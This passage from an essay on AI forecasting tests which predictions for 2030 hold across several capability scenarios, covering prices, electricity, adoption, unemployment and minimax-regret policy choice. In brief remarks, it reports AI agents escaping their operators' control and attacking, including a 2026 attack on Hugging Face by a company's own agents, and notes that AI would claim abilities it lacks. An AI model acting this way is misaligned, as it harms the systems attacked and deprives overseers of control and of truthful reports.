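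As a result, adoption is high in every new scenario with a capability score of 3 or more. None describes very capable AI that spreads slowly, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies if capabilities keep improving. The Government Office for Science acknowledges, in discussing the scenarios' limitations, that high capability could coexist with low adoption. But a treasury official who tested a budget only against the five scenarios would not learn how tax revenue changes if AI becomes very capable and firms hardly use it.

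Events can also happen in a combination that no scenario writer chose. The Office published its new set of scenarios in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. In Open Frontier, AI systems sometimes become attackers after their operators lose control of them, but powerful models are freely available and AI progress has slowed. The real attack came from a leading company's own agents while progress was fast.

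To prepare for such surprises, the Office recommends adding shocks to the scenarios. Officials might ask what happens if a policy they rely on fails, if a trend they expect to continue stops, or if something they consider very unlikely occurs. In one of its examples, safety checks agreed by governments and leading laboratories fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses. Adding shocks makes up for some of the combinations the scenarios leave out, though officials still have to think of each shock.

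War games can help with that, because the players make decisions that a scenario writer would not have made. They are also easy enough to repeat with different people, including some who think the whole scenario is wrong.

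## Which predictions for 2030 are robust

A robust prediction holds across all the plausible models and scenarios, not only the most likely one, so a forecaster can make it without knowing which scenario will come true. "The best model will score 215 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the start of 2030" is a reasonable guess if the recent trend lasts, but it is wrong if the trend speeds up or slows down. "AI will use more electricity in 2030 than it did in 2026" is less interesting, but it is much harder to imagine a future that would make it false.

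### Planning without agreed probabilities

The idea comes from work on decision-making. Lempert, Popper and Bankes wrote *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) to help governments plan under deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. All three problems apply to AI in 2030. Economists disagree about how AI affects employment, forecasters disagree about dates, and a shareholder and a clerk may value the same automated office very differently.

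In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators what American life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically. Another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. Some of the predictions proved broadly right, but Lempert and colleagues point out that nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would. They therefore looked for conclusions that hold across hundreds or even millions of computer-generated futures, instead of trying to find the right forecast.

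They test a conclusion by searching for a plausible future in which it fails. The longer they search without finding one, the stronger the conclusion. The search is only as good as the set of futures it covers, so they advise including a few that may turn out to be impossible, because leaving out a plausible one is more dangerous.

Nobody has a model of AI and society good enough to generate a million believable futures, but a forecaster can run a small version of the test by hand. She states the prediction with a quantity, a threshold and a date, so that it can be proved wrong. She then checks whether it would hold if AI progress stalls, slows, continues, accelerates or is deliberately paused, and keeps it only if it holds in all five futures. The table gives a rough Epoch index score for each future, starting from GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026.

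| Future | What happens | Best score at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | The best models stop improving in early 2027 | About 170 |
| Slowdown | The index grows at half its recent pace | About 190 |
| Continued growth | The index keeps rising by 14 to 16 points a year | 214 to 220 |
| Acceleration | The whole field matches METR's estimate for Anthropic, about 29 points a year | About 260 |
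| Pause | Growth continues until 2028, when governments stop the training of more capable models but let companies sell existing ones | About 187 |

These futures describe only capability. A prediction about jobs or adoption must also hold whether firms take up AI quickly or slowly.

### Eight predictions put to the test

| Prediction for the start of 2030 | Evidence | What threatens it | Verdict |
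|---|---|---|---|
| The best public AI system outperforms the best of November 2026 | Test scores were still rising, and Anthropic had stronger models in reserve | Stall | Robust, but modest |
| The cheapest way to do a job that 2026 models can do costs at most half as much | Estimates of the yearly fall run from 40 per cent to 13-fold | A ban on all new models, or a severe chip shortage | Robust if neither happens |
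| AI still often fails at some everyday task that most adults find easy | The best model misread half the clocks in one test | Acceleration | Robust if physical tasks count |
| The best systems score at least 95 per cent on most tests in use in 2026 | Leading tests often saturate within two years | Stall | Not robust |
| The leading sector uses AI in at least twice as large a share of working hours as the slowest | Adoption already differs widely by sector and size of firm | Acceleration | Robust |
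| No more than five companies can train a frontier model | Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power | Slowdown | Not robust |
| AI uses more electricity in 2029 than in 2026 | Companies are building far more data centres | A stall followed by a financial crash | Robust |
| AI has pushed unemployment above 10 per cent in Britain or the United States | Scenarios disagree | Slow adoption in any of the five futures | Not robust, and neither is its opposite |

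The prediction about the best public system holds even in the stall scenario, because a company only has to release a system slightly better than the one it sold in November 2026. The prediction would fail if governments withdrew all advanced models from public use. That is possible, but it would go well beyond any pause governments or companies have tried so far.

The predictions also share weaknesses. A long stall would prove the one about test scores wrong and could weaken those about prices and electricity. If one fails, a planner should trust the others less.

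### How fast AI is getting cheaper

All measurements of the price of a fixed level of AI performance show that it has fallen, but the estimated rates differ widely. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and they attribute roughly a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold in a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a fall of only about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

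Suppose a company pays $1,000 to have AI do a job at the start of 2027. Three years later, the same job would cost about $216 if prices fell each year by 40 per cent, $8 if they fell each year fivefold, and less than 50 cents if they fell each year 13-fold.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Roodman and his colleague Emberson looked for the cheapest way to complete tasks at a given level, even if that meant changing the model or its settings. Zhu used 21,024 posted prices to estimate how the whole market charges for capability. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model will see their costs fall much more than prices across the market. Posted prices also leave out private discounts, which may have grown or shrunk.

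Even Zhu's figure depends on how one measures capability. Different ways of handling measurement error and suspect benchmarks give yearly falls of between 29 and 59 per cent. The fall was also uneven, with half of it coming in two months of 2025. Zhu found no fall in the first seven months of 2026, although the margin of error ranges from a 17 per cent drop to a 32 per cent rise.

Zhu's 40 per cent is a fall in the price per token, but customers pay for finished work. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses, and models that reason at length use many. If the price per token halves but a newer model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50 per cent more.

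Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman had identified as the cheapest at some level. Zhu acknowledges that such data can't test their 13-fold estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most advanced models was nevertheless rising three- to 18-fold a year. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising cost per task to models doing longer tasks. It estimates that models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't increased.

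The 3 per cent figure covers only successful attempts. At that horizon a model fails half the time, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, an employer pays about 6 per cent for each success, and somebody still has to find the failures. The saving is large where checking is easy, but there may be none where checking takes as long as doing the work. Even so, the argument explains how a company's AI bill can grow while the price of any particular job falls.

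A prediction about prices therefore has to hold the work constant. "AI will be cheaper in 2030" could be true or false depending on whether one compares the price of the same job or the total bill. "The cheapest way to do a job that 2026 models can do will cost at most half as much" is clearer, and it requires the price to fall by only 21 per cent a year for three years.

Past rates don't guarantee that much. Zhu warns that the rate describes the months studied and doesn't support a forecast. The way prices fell is better evidence. The posted prices of existing models dropped by only about 7 per cent a year, and nearly all the savings came when companies released new models, including small ones such as GPT-5 nano. Companies could still make smaller models that match old ones during a stall or pause at the frontier, but not under a ban on all new models. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip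 factories could also push prices up.

### Electricity

In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice the 415 they used in 2024. For 2035, it projected a range from about 700 terawatt-hours if growth faltered to 1,700 if AI boomed. These figures include data centres that stream films and store photographs, but AI is the main reason for the growth.

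The agency's highest forecast of electricity use is more than twice its lowest, but even the lowest is about 70 per cent above the 2024 level. All the forecasts therefore support the prediction that use will rise, though anyone planning a power station needs to know which one is right.

More efficient chips and models could keep AI's total energy use from growing. If the energy needed for each task fell by 90%, total use would grow only if people ran more than ten times as many tasks, and they may not. Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the chips now being installed could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for them.

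A crash would hurt new construction much more than existing sites. Once a company has paid for its chips, electricity is a small part of the cost of using them, so it makes sense for the company to keep them running even at low prices. A pause in training wouldn't stop customers from using existing models either. AI could use less electricity in 2029 than in 2026, but only if demand collapsed and stayed low while the data centres under construction stood empty.

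### Uneven abilities and uneven adoption

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people. AI agents failed about one in three attempts on structured tests. Developers have released better models since, so these numbers are probably out of date.

It is safer to predict that AI will still have some weaknesses in 2030 than to predict which ones. The prediction that AI won't be able to read clocks in 2030, for example, depends on no developer fixing a well-publicised fault. Some fault of this kind is more likely to remain, because new ones keep turning up as people give AI new kinds of work.

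This prediction is most likely to fail if AI progress accelerates. In the British scenario Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, so the gaps in its ability to do computer work might disappear. Gaps in physical work would remain, since robots lag behind software even in the OECD's fastest scenario. The prediction is therefore robust for everyday tasks in general, but not for computer work.

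Unevenness also makes it hard to tell how much work remains. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system better than people in 80 per cent of domains could be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on the other 20 per cent. The prediction that gaps will remain is robust, but it gives little indication of when the last important one will close.

Differences in adoption should last too, if they are measured by the share of working hours in which people use AI. About one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did, according to the Government Office for Science. Use was higher in large firms, and in the information and communications, finance and property sectors. By 2030 nearly every hospital and bank may use AI for something, so the share of firms using it would no longer show a gap between them. Hours of use would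 still distinguish a bank that relies on AI all day from a hospital that uses it to transcribe notes.

Finance, professional services and technology are among the fastest adopters even in Take-Off. Sectors also differ in how much of their work is physical and how many permissions they need, and neither depends much on how fast AI progresses. Requiring a twofold gap could be too strict for a rich country where every sector adopts quickly, but three years is a short time for construction to catch up with software.

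### Predictions that depend on one kind of future

The prediction about saturated tests sounds safe, because many tests have already become too easy for AI models. Researchers introduced MMLU, a general knowledge test, in 2020 and meant it to be difficult. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent, and three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, close to human experts.

If growth continued, the prediction would almost certainly come true. If the best model scores 50 per cent on a test at the start of 2027, its odds of success must rise from 1:1 to 19:1 to reach 95 per cent. That would take three years at 2.7-fold growth per year. On FrontierMath, the odds rose about 23-fold in the nine months to September 2026. A quarter of that pace, on a logarithmic scale, would be enough, but Epoch changed the questions during that period, and scores on few tests have risen so fast.

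If progress stalled, though, tests that are hard now would stay hard. The result also depends on what counts as saturated. Of the 64 benchmarks in Zhu's collection, leading models scored within two percentage points of the maximum on one, within five points on three, and within ten points on six. So "most tests will be saturated" needs several years of further progress to come true, and "saturated" needs a definition before anyone can score the prediction.

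AI development is less likely to stay concentrated in a few companies if progress slows than if it speeds up, because the leaders would gain less from enormous training runs and their rivals would have time to catch up. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that five large cloud companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, which should help them stay ahead. But the Government Office for Science cites an estimate that downloadable models match the best private ones after about three months.

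Ownership of computing power may well stay concentrated, since data centres cost billions and last for years. The forecast that a few companies will own most of the chips is more robust than the forecast that those companies will have the only good models, though people often treat the two as a single prediction.

The prediction that unemployment will exceed 10 per cent fails the test most clearly. The technology is the same in two of the British scenarios, yet unemployment stays stable in one and reaches recession levels in the other. The outcome depends on what employers, consumers and governments do with AI, and nobody has a reliable trend for that.

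The opposite prediction, that AI won't cause mass unemployment by 2030, is more likely to be right on current evidence, but it isn't robust either. It could prove false if AI progress accelerated and adoption was fast, and a government that relied on it would have no programme ready. When neither a prediction nor its opposite is robust, forecasters should give a probability instead.

### Findings that all five British scenarios share

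The Government Office for Science lists seven findings that recur in most or all of its scenarios, but warns against reading them as predictions. Some of the findings hold across scenarios that differ in other respects, but the Office built others into the scenarios from the start.

The five scenarios agree that AI will keep improving because the Office assumed it would. Every point on the Office's capability scale has AI improving, and none of the scenarios contains a real stall. The Office also assumed wider adoption, since even the lowest adoption score means widespread use.

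No scenario includes a successful pause either. The Office assumes throughout that neither regulation nor a public backlash stops AI from developing as described. The scenarios are meant for testing British policy, so it makes sense to leave that policy out of them. But American or Chinese decisions could also stop progress, and after the pauses of 2026 the set should include a scenario in which that happens. Lempert and colleagues would call the current set too narrow.

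The finding that the market will stay highly concentrated contradicts the Office's own Open Frontier scenario, in which companies from many countries compete with the leaders. The Office should therefore have been less confident in this finding.

Two more findings are that AI could bring widespread benefits and that it could cause serious harm. These are useful warnings, but they only describe possibilities, so nothing that happens by 2030 could prove them wrong.

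The remaining findings are more robust. In all five scenarios, adoption is uneven and office workers hand over more routine tasks to AI, even where few lose their jobs. The United States and China remain rivals even in Augmented Growth, where allied countries agree on safety standards. The experts chose these scenarios for contrast, so findings common to all of them are somewhat more credible. They would be more credible still if a second team, with different assumptions, had reached the same findings.

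### Precise predictions that can still survive

Anyone can make a prediction robust by making it vague. "AI will matter in 2030" would be true in almost any plausible future, but it is too vague to be useful. A more informative prediction rules out more outcomes, so there are more ways for it to be wrong.

A looser prediction is more likely to be true but less informative. The best model of 2030 scores at least 160 on the Epoch index in all five futures, but GPT-6 Astra had already passed that score. "At least 180" fails only in the stall. "At least 200" also fails in the slowdown and the pause, and "between 214 and 220" holds only if the recent trend continues almost exactly. The choice depends on how much risk a planner accepts, but for many purposes "at least 180" is the most useful, because it rules out a world in which AI has barely improved and still holds in four of the five futures.

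Forecasters can predict more if they state conditions. For example, a forecaster might say that the best score will exceed 200 if training compute grows at least threefold a year until 2030. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, that growth adds about seven points a year. Algorithms that double in efficiency each year would add another four or five, bringing the best score to about 206 at the start of 2030. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so assuming that it only doubles leaves some room for a slowdown.

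People must be able to check the condition separately from the prediction. "If progress continues, AI will be much better" is empty because the condition contains the conclusion. The statement about compute, by contrast, could turn out to be false. If companies built the chips and the score stayed at 185, forecasters would learn that more compute no longer raises the score as it used to.

The same approach gives a rough estimate of the effect on unemployment. LEAP's experts expect AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030. If it saved a third of the time in those hours, employers could produce the same output with 6 per cent less work. Some would produce more instead of cutting staff, so unemployment would probably rise by less than six percentage points. The estimate leaves out jobs that AI has taken over completely, because nobody works those hours any more. It also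 leaves out any recession caused by falling wages. But it suggests that an unemployment crisis would require AI to replace whole jobs or spread much further than the experts expect.

Forecasts often get the order of events right even when their dates are wrong. Software firms will probably reorganise around AI before construction firms do, whether that takes three years or 15, because a change in the overall pace affects both. A college can use this order to decide which courses to revise first without knowing when AGI will arrive.

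Sarma and colleagues similarly rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals, and specific dates and estimates of economic impact as weak ones. Their ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well the signals have predicted AI, so a "high" rating is not a probability. Forecasts also become less certain with each step from chips to capability to jobs, and policymakers usually care most about jobs.

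### From predictions to decisions

Governments can't wait until every important prediction is robust. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are worth having in any future, such as officials who understand AI and can test it independently. For other policies, they want governments to state which assumptions each policy depends on and what evidence would make them reconsider. They suggest that anyone who expects slow progress should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

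The trigger about software has already proved ambiguous. In April 2026, an Epoch AI report presented evidence that AI could do some coding tasks that take people weeks, but it is unclear whether "some" is enough. METR's measurements in November put the 50 per cent horizon at about one week, so an official could argue either that the trigger had been met or that it hadn't. The trigger about research is probably still some way off. Epoch's David Owen and Lynette Bye wrote in October that AI couldn't yet automate AI research, though they added that AI would claim it could.

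Sarma and colleagues caution against letting such triggers set off a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a threshold means as soon as AI crosses it. A trigger works better when it prompts a review of the policy. Its definition should include the measure, the success rate, the independent body that does the testing, and who must review the policy within, say, two months.

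Different policies also need different triggers. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to what models can do. Support for displaced workers can respond to what happens in the labour market, but only if the government has already built the programme, which can take years.

Lempert and colleagues offer a way to compare such choices, based on an idea from the statistician L. J. Savage. The regret of an option in a given future is how much worse it does than the option that would have been best there:

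regret(j, f) = max over k of value(k, f) − value(j, f)

Here f is the future, j is the option under review and k runs through all the options. Suppose a government is choosing a retraining policy in 2027. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the net benefit in billions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

| Option | Few jobs lost | Gradual losses | Sudden losses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
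| Wait until jobs disappear | 0 (0) | 2 (2) | 1 (3) | 3 |
| Launch the full programme now | −1 (1) | 4 (0) | 4 (0) | 1 |
| Start small and expand if a trigger is met | −0.2 (0.2) | 3.5 (0.5) | 3.2 (0.8) | 0.8 |

Starting small is not the best option in any of these futures, so an analyst who optimised for a single forecast would never choose it. But its largest regret, meaning the furthest it falls short of the best option in any one future, is smaller than that of any other option.

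Savage's rule of picking the option with the smallest maximum regret ignores probability. This is a serious weakness, because adding an extremely unlikely disaster to the table can change the answer. Lempert and colleagues therefore suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. If gradual and sudden losses are equally likely, waiting has the lowest expected regret when the chance of serious job losses is below about 10 per cent, and the full programme has the lowest when it is above about 55 per cent. Between those figures, starting small has the lowest, so two ministers who put the chance at 15 and 50 per cent can still support the same policy.

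This result holds only if the small programme can be expanded in time. If sudden job losses came so fast that it gained only £1.5 billion, its regret in that future would rise to £2.5 billion, and launching the full programme now would have the smallest maximum regret. The ministers would do better to find out how long the expansion takes than to argue about when AGI will arrive.
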